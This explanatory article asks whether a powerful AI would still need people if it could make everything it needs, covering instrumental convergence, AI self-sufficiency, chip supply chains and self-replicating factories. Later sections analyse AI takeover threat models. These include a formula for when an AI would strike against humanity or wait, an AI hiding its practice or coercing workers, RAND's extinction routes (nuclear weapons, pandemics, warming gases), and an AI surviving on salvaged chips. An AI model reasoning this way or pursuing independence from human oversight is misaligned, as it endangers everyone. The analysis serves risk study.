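# Would a powerful AI still need people if it could make everything it needs?

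## What does it mean for an AI to need people?

AI systems run on machines that people build and look after. Miners dig the quartz and copper, technicians make the chips, and electricians keep the power on. When someone suggests that a future AI could overpower humanity, people often answer that it would then lose the workers who keep it running. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have asked how strongly this dependence would restrain a powerful AI and whether the dependence would last. The same questions apply to a ruler who commands such an AI and no longer needs soldiers, clerks or taxpayers.

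Most of the debate concerns optimisers, which are systems that choose their actions by how well they bring about some goal. A chess program is a very narrow optimiser. It compares the available moves and plays the one it rates most likely to win. The goal can be anything, and the system need not have feelings about it.

### Why most goals favour gathering resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to counteract these tendencies. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) refined this idea into instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi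 will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to keep running even though it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to acquire energy, metal and space, because it needs them to run more computers and calculate faster. A system whose goal is to cure a disease would have the same reasons.

An AI with a modest goal may still keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each test adds less than the last, but the agent goes on testing if using the resources has no drawback and it has no better use for them. Bostrom also describes cases where gathering resources is not worthwhile. An agent without the technology to collect them easily may do better to leave them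 alone, and an agent that starts late may find that its rivals have taken everything. A machine that could make everything it needs would have that technology, so the ability that freed it from people would also make the matter around them more useful to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into mathematics. They divide the world into regions and give the agent a utility (a number for how far the outcome meets its goal) that is the sum of a score for each region:

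U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score doesn't depend on what happens there. Let u be the highest total score the agent can get elsewhere without taking any resources from the region. Suppose some course of action inside the region replaces all the resources it uses, as a solar panel replaces the energy used to make it, and leaves a surplus that lets the agent score more than u elsewhere. Then every optimal plan for an indifferent agent takes resources from the region.

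The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the conclusion holds whenever the surplus raises the total elsewhere above u + Δ. For example, suppose people live in the region, u is 100, and the region's energy would raise the total elsewhere to 130. If Δ is 10, the agent still draws on the region, because 130 is more than 110. If Δ is 40, the threshold is 140, so the proof no longer applies, and the agent might or might not leave the region alone.

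The theorem covers less than it may seem to, because an agent can gain resources by buying them as well as by seizing them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agent would trade and cooperate for as long as that gained it more than taking what it wanted by force or other means. The theorem does not determine whether taking would ever become the better option, since that depends on the drawbacks of each in the real world. They also concede that their agent always finds the best plan and stands outside the world it acts on. A real system would have to discover its plans, and it would run on hardware that somebody could switch off.

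Some philosophers doubt that convergence holds for "almost any goal". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers a rational agent with randomly selected desires. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires, but puts the odds that the agent acts to secure its survival or acquire resources at no better than even. His results depend heavily on which choices his models include, because resources are useful across a series of later decisions, and a model that omits those decisions will miss most of that value. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, including whether any rise in the odds of success is enough. These objections narrow the idea but do not refute it. It is most secure for an optimiser with no built-in limit on its efforts and a long-term goal that more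 matter and energy would help it achieve.

### The thought experiment

Suppose such an optimiser could make everything it needs from rock, water, air and sunlight, without needing a person to dig, assemble, repair or explain anything at any stage. Would it still have any reason to work with people?

The question is only interesting if the AI's goal leaves people out. An AI that valued human welfare for its own sake would have a reason to look after people even if it could make everything it needed. Human cooperation here means any work, knowledge or permission that people supply, whether they do so willingly, for pay, or because they are deceived or threatened.

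Those who answer "no" reason roughly as follows:

1. An actor must stay on terms with those whose help it needs and cannot replace.
2. A self-sufficient AI can replace all the help that people give.
3. So a self-sufficient AI need not stay on terms with people, and the restraint that came from needing them ends.

Bostrom warns that an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would serve people if that were the best way to get more digits. If circumstances changed so that destroying humanity yielded more, its behaviour would change at once. Becoming able to make everything it needs could be one such change.

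The hope that machines will treat people well because they need them is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which began as a newspaper article called "Darwin among the Machines", a scholar in an imaginary country argues that machines are evolving and will come to rule. He thinks machines can reproduce even if they need people to do it, just as red clover needs the bumblebee. He allows that they may treat people kindly, because they will need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. But this would be like a farmer's kindness to a working horse, and it does not reassure him. He persuades his countrymen to destroy the machines.

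The numbered argument can fail in two places. One is the assumption that depending on people restrains an actor. An actor can get the help it needs without goodwill, by paying people who do not ask what the work is for, or by tricking or forcing them. Slaveholders depended on enslaved workers but did not have to answer to them. An AI that relied on ten thousand technicians would not thereby have a reason to stay on good terms with the other eight billion of us. People hold a human check on an actor when they can stop it or change what it does by withholding something it needs. This requires that enough of them know what they are supplying and that they can stop together. If they cannot, a powerful AI could be dangerous well before it stopped needing people.

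The argument can also fail after the AI becomes independent, because needing people is only one reason to cooperate with them. People might still sell some things for less than it would cost the AI to make them. The AI might lose more than it gained by fighting them. It might have bound itself to a bargain, or have other powerful actors to worry about. Self-sufficiency neither implies nor rules out any of these reasons, so the conclusion in the list above is only that one particular restraint would be gone, not that a self-sufficient AI would turn on people.

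### When an AI population counts as self-sufficient

The most exact definition of AI self-sufficiency in recent use comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. *Self-sufficient AI*, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence on 5 January 2026, describes a population of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

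"Indefinitely" makes this a hard test. A data centre that ran for a month with no one inside would not pass. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, the buildings and the chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants, and later find substitutes as materials ran short. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra puts the condition as needing no "cognitive or physical inputs" from human labour. Her condition is weaker than the thought experiment's, because her AIs could start with the mines and factories that people left behind. A further question is what share of its own parts and materials such an industry could supply, which engineers call its closure.

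Cotra makes the milestone depend on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI systems could run every step of their own production, but people still built and maintained the power plants. If those people all died, the AIs might not get enough robots working in time to save the grid, in which case they were not self-sufficient despite having the ability. Cotra grants that they might find some clever way out. She considers the deployment condition an advantage because it leads people to disagree about what will happen, while a dispute over "general intelligence" might be only about what the term means. For example, she expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, and others may predict otherwise.

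She ties the milestone to human extinction because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. She does not tie it to every kind of takeover. AI systems could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. An AI's need for people is therefore some evidence that it would not deliberately kill them all, provided it understands that it depends on them, but much weaker evidence that it would obey them.

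Human help could also remain valuable to a self-sufficient AI. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes managing without people from being better off without them. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all there without human involvement, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner only adds overhead to a computer. If an AI industry produced 100 units a year with people and 5 without them, it might survive their extinction, but it would lose 95 per cent of its output. An optimiser that wanted the output would therefore have a strong reason to keep people working. In the second line of the numbered argument, "can replace" could mean replacing people however much output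 is lost, or only when none is lost. The reason to keep people working weakens gradually as that loss shrinks.

### Labour, knowledge and permission

What people supply is of several kinds, and an AI could stop needing one long before another.

An AI that needs people for their labour needs them to do physical work. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its exact instructions. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes no one would put up with it. Each of these workers would be easy to replace, so they would have power only if they refused as a group. That power would shrink as their numbers fell. Cotra points out that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced or willing helpers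 could matter a great deal.

An AI may need people for their knowledge as well as their labour. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would take decades to restart the factories, even with billions of people willing to work, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which workers have but have not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do such work because automating it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. If she is right, an AI's need for human knowledge is easier to end permanently than its need for labour, because workers can still withhold future labour but cannot take back what they have taught a machine.

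An AI can need people's permission as well as their labour and knowledge. Permission includes the licence to build, the connection to the grid, and the decision each day not to switch the system off. Cotra's point about deployment is partly about permission, since somebody has to allow the automated mines and factories, or fail to notice them. Self-sufficiency by definition ends an AI's need for labour and knowledge, but its need for permission depends on whether people could still stop it. An AI that could make everything for itself would still need permission for as long as people could wreck its factories, while one that people could no longer stop would not need it, even if it still needed miners.

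Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play that introduced the word "robot", is about robots that confuse these needs. It opened in Prague in January 1921. Its robots are artificial workers of flesh and bone, made by a secret process recorded in old Rossum's manuscript. When they revolt and surround the factory, Busman, one of the managers, proposes trading the manuscript for safe passage, since the robots cannot make more robots without it. The plan is sound, but it fails because Helena, the director's wife, burnt both copies of the manuscript that morning.

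The robots storm the building and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he "works with his hands like the Robots". The dead include the people who knew the most about how to make robots. A year later the robots have dug a billion tons of coal and have nine million spindles turning, but eight million robots have died. Their leader offers Alquist the whole earth for the formula, which he does not know. The robots had depended completely on people all along, but this did not restrain them because they had not understood it.

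## How much does AI depend on people today?

An AI model runs on chips that wear out, so it depends on the people who make, house and power them. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that output in every major sector of the economy would still fall by 100 per cent if all human work stopped. Tractors and combine harvesters have greatly raised what a farmer can grow, but they would stand idle without farmers. The figure is too high for the first few days or weeks, because a solar farm can keep producing electricity with nobody there. It is about right over any period long enough for equipment to break and need replacing.

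### From the quartz mine to the power station

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. To make wafers, manufacturers melt silicon in a very pure crucible made from high-purity quartz, dip in a seed crystal, slowly draw out one large crystal and saw it into discs. Most of the quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people where two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, run the mines. They supply over 80 per cent of the world's high-purity quartz according to Hunterbrook's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*, and 70 to 90 per cent according to Konvoy's *Semiconductor’s Reliance on North Carolina* (2026). Neither estimate is an official statistic. Hunterbrook discloses trading positions alongside its reporting, and Konvoy writes for investors.

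Sibelco's *Spruce Pine* page describes the work there as mining the rock, separating the quartz from feldspar and mica, and analysing samples in laboratories. This may not take many people. When The Quartz Corp closed one of its Spruce Pine plants indefinitely because of market conditions, it cut only 20 to 30 jobs, though more people may have worked there. Meanwhile, Sibelco was spending $200 million to double its capacity in the town and was due to finish in 2025.

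Losing those few people could still matter a lot. Hunterbrook cites an industry expert's claim, quoted in Ed Conway's book *Material World*, that sabotaging the two mines could end the world's production of semiconductors and solar panels within six months. Hurricane Helene partly tested this in September 2024, when both companies closed and floods destroyed more than 30 miles of the region's only railway line. Konvoy describes a brief scare about chip supply. Manufacturers hold stocks of quartz, so a short closure is weak evidence of what a permanent one would do.

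Finished wafers go to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds up the circuits in layers. Lithography machines print the pattern of each layer with light, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of them. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 44,000 employees, 5,100 suppliers and over 60 locations on three continents. ASML sold 535 systems that year, or one for every 82 employees. That ratio overstates ASML's own labour per machine, because many employees design future models or maintain machines sold years ago, but it leaves out everyone who works for the suppliers.

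ASML's machines still need people to maintain them after delivery. In ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, the finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that customer support engineers now use AI in the field to diagnose machines and make preventive maintenance more efficient. AI makes these engineers more productive, but they are still needed. Early in 2026 the company announced a net cut of about 1,700 jobs, roughly 4 per cent of its staff, but Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) attributes the cut to simplifying processes and decision-making. The cuts fell on engineering and leadership roles, while ASML, the best-documented firm in the chain, expected its manufacturing and customer support teams to keep growing.

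Fabs are already highly automated. Lee supposes that machines do most of the routine work and that people remain because the machines sometimes need fixing, often in the middle of the night. He asks whether removing the workers would make a fab run much faster, since the incentive is modest if it would only save their wages. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the leading AI chips, and new fabs are hard to staff.

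The chip goes from the fab to a packaging plant, which joins the processor to memory chips and mounts them on a base that carries power and data. Machines place and bond the parts, while people keep the machines supplied and trace faults. Technicians then install the packaged chips in a data centre. Software can detect that a chip has failed and move its work elsewhere, but somebody has to open the rack and replace the board, the cable or the leaking hose. The data centre also depends on power stations and lines, which need operators, fuel suppliers and repair crews. The repair crews do much of their work up poles, in trenches and in crawl spaces, where no two jobs are quite alike.

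### What robots can take over

Humanoid robots are the machines most likely to fit into places designed for people. In 2026, Cotra put production at thousands or tens of thousands of units, using 10,000 a year as a working figure, and said the robots were not yet very useful. According to Lee, this is because a simpler robot can usually do 90 per cent of a task more cheaply. For example, a company can bolt an arm to the factory floor and pay a person to set a box of parts beside it, so the robot never has to walk. Cotra notes that even nearly fully automated factories have people to pick things up and put them down.

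Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoids back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their "brains", as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If so, existing robots could quickly become useful once better AI controlled them. Lee puts more weight on their bodies. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is a matter of physics, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which a human hand judges with a great many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot on. She also gave the usual reply that self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with lidar and radar, and a robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. Lee allows that clumsy hands might be good enough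 if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

He is more worried about running time and repair. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. These figures are illustrative, but the number of people a robot workforce needs depends heavily on them. If 1,000 robots each worked for seven days and then needed a technician for one, an average of 125 would be under repair each day, requiring 125 technicians. If robots could do the repairs themselves, 125 of the 875 working robots would repair the others, leaving 750 for other work and requiring no human technicians. So for an AI without people, whether robots can repair each other and make the spare parts matters more than how often they break.

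Lee's other evidence comes from machines that already work. He visited Starship, a company that makes wheeled delivery robots, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that upkeep and thin profit margins slowed their spread. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but the company still needs years to build its fleet and win approval to run it. This evidence concerns businesses that had to make a profit while cheap human labour was available. An AI that had lost its human workers could not fall back on human labour and might accept robots that no company would buy.

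### How many people does it take?

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, but nobody has measured the number. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, recording what people and robots do at each step and how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and then to repeat the mapping as automation spreads.

One difficulty in counting the people AI depends on is deciding where to stop. ASML employs about 44,000 people. If each of its 5,100 suppliers had 100 people working on ASML's orders (an invented figure), that would add 510,000, and those suppliers have suppliers too. All these people need food, housing, roads and doctors. Collier similarly said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. A count that followed every link would include most of the world's workforce, although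 much of their work has nothing to do with AI.

The AI might also need far fewer people than now do the work. Companies hire people wherever that is cheaper than using a machine, and the same supply chain also serves phones, cars and televisions. An AI that only had to keep its existing chips running could do without most of that chain. But Lee doubts that a few thousand people would ever be enough, even with millions of robots to help them, because the work is too spread out. If the AI needs ore from a particular mine in Chile, and robots can do 99 per cent of the job there, someone still has to be at that mine for the other 1 per cent. Lee does not know whether the AI would need millions of people or hundreds of millions.

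The number of people AI needs also depends on the period considered. A data centre might run through a night without faults with nobody inside. Over a month it would need technicians and power workers, and over ten years it would need the chip industry. A useful count would therefore give a separate number for each period, and today those numbers would rise steeply as the period lengthened.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

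Headcounts also don't distinguish workers who could be replaced by anyone with a week's training from those whose knowledge took years to acquire. Lee's thought experiment, in which the semiconductor workforce disappears but its machines and textbooks remain, is about the second kind. Lee says that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that one machine needs to avoid a certain fault. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds that engineers pass on much of this tacit knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy. Lee suspects the same difficulty may be slowing the effort to make advanced chips in America. His estimate of "decades" is still a guess, and it is for people relearning the work at human speed.

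Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on the work, and that a capable AI could relearn it by experiment. The first reply requires the training to happen while the experts are still there to learn from. It is most convincing where automation pays best, as in a leading fab. Collier pointed out that the thousands of components further up the supply chain are less profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from one broad body of data.

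Cotra's second reply works even if the experts are gone, but experiments take time. Suppose a trial batch of chips takes three months to pass through a fab, and an AI needs 40 rounds of trial and error, each building on the last. That takes ten years however fast the AI thinks. It could shorten the wait by testing many settings at once, simulating the process, or learning more from each failure than a person would. Cotra and Lee mainly disagree about how much these shortcuts would help, and nobody has tested this. An AI trained on the fab's records beforehand would need far fewer rounds.

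### What would fail first if everyone vanished?

Without people, the electricity would fail first in most places. Software does much of the balancing of a grid, but people handle the faults it can't. Power stations that burn coal or gas would stop when their fuel ran out, and each station that shut down would leave the others with more to supply. Guesses at how long a large grid would keep running range from a few days to about two weeks. Data centres have emergency batteries and diesel generators, but people have to refill the fuel tanks.

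Cooling would stop when the power did, or sooner wherever a pump failed, and chips that overheat shut themselves down within minutes. Spare parts would become the limit only if the AI could keep both power and cooling running, perhaps with its own solar panels and batteries. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. If each chip lasted six years, a fleet of a million would need around 167,000 replacements a year, and the industry that makes them would have just lost all its workers.

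AI safety writers disagree about whether a much smaller AI could avoid depending on people. In one scenario, an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots it operates remotely. The robots collect chips and panels from empty buildings, and each working chip and panel runs another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. They could keep running if the grid failed. Home solar systems usually switch off when the grid does, but a competent engineer could get around that with car batteries and some wiring.

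The two sides are closer than they first seem. Sceptics who predict collapse within weeks are usually thinking of an AI that needs the grid, and some of them accept that an AI with its own power could rebuild industry, slowly and with difficulty. The two sides still disagree about how long that would take. The most pessimistic guesses run from 300 to 3,000 years, on the grounds that people have already mined the most accessible ores and that a scavenging AI would have very little computing power.

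Optimists reply that an AI would not have to copy the present chip industry, which people designed to make chips cheaply and in huge numbers. It could draw circuits with an electron beam instead of printing them with light. Electron-beam machines can make finer patterns than ASML's and are far easier to build, but they are extremely slow, while one of ASML's machines processes 230 wafers an hour. An AI with no competitors and no deadline might be willing to fill square kilometres of warehouse with slow machines, even though no company could make money that way.

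Salvage would also last much longer for a small AI than for a large one. An AI running 10,000 chips that each lasted six years would use up about 1,700 a year, so a stock of one million would last 600 years if stored chips did not decay. Some optimists expect well-kept chips to last for decades, which would stretch the stock further. The stock would run out sooner if the AI tried to grow. Better software would help for a while by letting the AI run more copies of itself on the same hardware, but Planned Obsolescence argues that these gains would eventually run out too. An AI living on salvaged chips would have survived humanity but would not yet be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

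The scenario depends most on its starting assumption that a single chip could hold an AI capable of directing a pair of robots through years of unfamiliar repairs. Without such an AI, the salvaged panels and chips would be of little use. The largest models of 2026 need several chips to run a single copy, and none has shown that it can do this work. If the assumption held, the rest of the scenario would be fairly plausible.

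### Would killing everyone doom the AI too?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would kill the people who run its power stations and make its chips, and would probably doom itself.

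An AI might believe it could take over the work people do for it. To be confident, it would have to practise, since even people with good hands need a long time to learn a skilled trade. But people could see it practising. AI Impacts thinks they would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or enslave the workers it needed until it had learned to replace them. It would then have to control many people in many countries, which is harder than winning over a chosen few.

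The argument assumes that the AI cares about surviving. AI Impacts defends this by pointing out that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources, but it does not rule out an AI that destroys itself along with everyone else, as some human murderers do. A commenter on the post, whose criticism is sharper, agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days but thinks the post misses obvious ways to reduce each difficulty because it never covers how an AI would try to solve the problem.

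AI Impacts calls the gamble unacceptable, but that depends on the AI's alternatives. Let p be the chance that it could rebuild after killing everyone now, and q the chance that people would shut it down or change its goals if it waited until it was self-sufficient. If it cares only about reaching the distant future with its goals intact, and would be safe once self-sufficient, it does better to wait whenever

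p < 1 − q

With p at 0.3 and q at 0.1, waiting gives the AI a 90 per cent chance and striking only 30 per cent. If the AI expects its developers to replace it next month, q might be 0.8, and striking looks better even though it would probably fail. So an AI's dependence on people protects them best when the AI feels secure and has time, and less when it is about to lose its chance or has misjudged p, as Čapek's robots did.

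### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every single human, not whether it would want to.

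The team examined three ways an AI might try to kill everyone. In the first, it sets off all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The team judged that this would be a catastrophe but that some people would probably survive, because humanity is too dispersed and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The second is a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. In the third, the AI secretly arranges the manufacture of a few hundred megatons of gases that warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide. That amount, which is less than the weight of plastic people produce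 each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

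An AI trying to wipe out humanity would have to keep running until it had killed the last survivors. According to passages of the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), AI's present infrastructure would almost certainly shut down during a pandemic once enough people had died, while isolated survivors were still out of reach. An AI that was willing to shut down after killing everyone would not need to be self-sufficient, and a protected data centre with a store of spare parts might last long enough. With warming gases, the AI might not need to last even that long, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years without upkeep.

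RAND found that human extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause it with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out a pandemic. They accepted that the warming gases were a true extinction threat and might refute their hypothesis, although they were unsure what an AI would contribute to such a plan. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

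The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, attacked the study the following month in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). The group objects that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would keep to three methods people had already thought of. It also argues that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control similarly could take its time over whatever came next and hire people for tasks it couldn't do. One commenter defended RAND's deliberate choice to limit its question to extinction, but thought the study overestimated the robots an attacker would need, because existing drones might already be able to spread a disease.

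The Observatory's point about control is the strongest reason not to take comfort from the fourth requirement. RAND's team imagined an AI that had to survive the collapse it was causing. An AI already in charge could keep using human workers, as Cotra points out, and would not need to cause a collapse until it had replaced them.

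## Could machines reproduce a whole economy without people, and how fast?

To do without human workers, an AI would need machines that could make more machines. Robots that assemble other robots would not be enough, because machines would also have to make the motors, smelt the metal for them and build the smelter. Engineers were working on this problem decades before modern AI, mostly because they wanted to build factories in space. More recently, researchers have used economic data to estimate how fast a fully automated industry could grow.

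### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine needs a plan of whatever it builds, so to copy itself completely it would seem to need a plan that included the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using one set of instructions in two ways. He imagined a general-purpose constructor that takes parts from a store and joins them according to its instructions. Given instructions for a constructor, it builds a second one. Another device then copies the instructions without acting on them and passes the copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process. Living cells work in a similar way, both reading their DNA and copying it.

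Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, conclude from this kind of work that a machine could in theory assemble every part of itself. This conclusion is about assembly, though, and the constructor described in the book has "an indefinitely large supply of parts of each kind", while a real one would need a source of parts.

### What closure requires

A system's closure is how much of what it needs it can supply itself, including parts, materials, energy and information. A factory has complete closure of parts only if it can make every part it contains, down to the last screw.

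Freitas and Merkle say a closed system must be able to work matter into every form it needs, generate enough energy of the right kinds, and direct every step of the process. They call the last requirement information closure. In today's industry, managers, engineers and skilled workers supply that information, much of it tacit knowledge. A closed system can still take in ore and sunlight from its surroundings, as long as nobody outside has to process them first.

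Freitas and Merkle point to American industry as proof that closure of matter and energy is possible. American factories can collectively make more factories, which is how the existing ones were made. People run these factories, but Freitas and Merkle count a system that makes all of its own structure as self-replicating whether people steer it by remote control or it steers itself. That definition is sensible for designing a moon base, but an industry steered by people would fail Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, so the American example doesn't show that information closure is possible. For information closure, they cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without help. But viruses do so on computers that people built and keep powered, so they are weak evidence about whether software could run a chip factory.

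They also mention Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, which turned iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations into finished cars, and credit it with nearly complete closure in making cars. But a plant that can make a car from ore cannot necessarily make another plant from ore. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets the stricter standard that a self-replicating factory must make every component of itself and every tool needed to make those components.

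### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 a NASA workshop considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle report the workshop's estimates that the job would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it made copies of itself first.

Compound growth accounts for the difference. At about 167 tons of cells a year, the machinery would take 6,000 years to finish. Suppose instead that it spent ten years doubling in mass every year, an invented rate. It would then weigh 102,400 tons and could make about 170,000 tons of cells a year, enough to finish in another six years.

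NASA followed this up with a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. The organisers had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating machines because the idea was controversial, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted that somebody examine it. Four participants formed their own team, and their chapter of NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) proposed a lunar factory that could build duplicates of itself, which could then do the same. Freitas, one of the four, described a version that would grow from a 100-ton "seed".

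The team planned to reach this in stages. First, a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from large ready-made pieces, such as circuit boards and arm joints. Later it would assemble those pieces from smaller ones, such as chips, motors and gears. Finally, the arms would build the machines that make the parts. Most of the difficulty is in the final stage, because the earlier stages rely on existing machines to make the parts.

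The study also divided closure into three tests: whether the factory can make every kind of part it contains, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. A factory that could make ball bearings might still fail because its bearings wore out faster than it could replace them. Designers would fill each gap by adding a machine, but that machine's own parts might open further gaps, so they would have to repeat the process until none remained. NASA's new leadership declined to fund the work, so the lunar factory remains a design on paper.

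### The last five per cent

Other early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, although these factories did not have to copy themselves. Engineers call the parts a factory cannot make for itself "vitamin parts", because the human body can make most of what it needs but has to get vitamin C from food.

A lunar factory with 95 per cent closure by mass would need only one tonne from Earth for every 20 tonnes of new machinery, which would greatly reduce launch costs. But if that one tonne consists of the chips that control everything, the other 19 tonnes are useless without it.

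A factory also needs more imports as it grows. A 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes of vitamin parts to double, then 10 tonnes to double again, then 20. If Earth can send only 5 tonnes a year, the factory can add only 100 tonnes a year, however large it becomes. If Earth sends nothing, growth stops at once, and the factory runs down as its chips fail.

Chips are the parts that self-replicating machines are most likely to be unable to make for themselves. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer, George Friedman, who put microelectronics at the top of everyone's list of "vitamin parts", the parts that must be supplied from outside, because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. They put the ratio at about 35,000 to one. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes more recent work by the engineer Alex Ellery, whose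 machines might also get their electronics, motors and sensors from Earth at first. The share of its own mass that a system can make is therefore a poor guide to its independence, because the lightest parts can be the hardest to make. An AI on Earth would face the same difficulty with any small but essential item that only people could supply.

### How fast could a closed economy grow?

Once closure is complete, growth depends on how quickly machines can produce their own replacements and additions. An economy's von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if it reinvests everything. A toy economy with one product, which serves as machinery, fuel and raw material, shows how to calculate this rate.

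Let K be the stock of machinery. Each unit of yearly output requires k units of machinery, so the stock produces K/k a year. Making each unit uses up a units as inputs, which leaves (1 − a)K/k. A fraction d of the machinery wears out each year. If everything left over becomes new machinery, the stock grows each year by

(1 − a)K/k − dK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/k − d

If a is 0.5, k is 0.6 and d is 0.1, then 60 units of machinery produce 100 units of output a year. Production uses up 50 of those 100 units, and 6 replace worn-out machinery. The remaining 44 are added to the stock of 60, so g is about 0.73 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by 0.73, or about 11 months.

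To survive without people, an economy only has to replace what wears out, which means that g must not fall below zero. With the same values of a and d, k could rise from 0.6 to 5 before g fell below zero, so the economy could need about eight times as much machinery for each unit of output and still sustain itself. Independence therefore depends far more on closure than on speed, and slow electron-beam machines might be good enough for an AI if it could make them.

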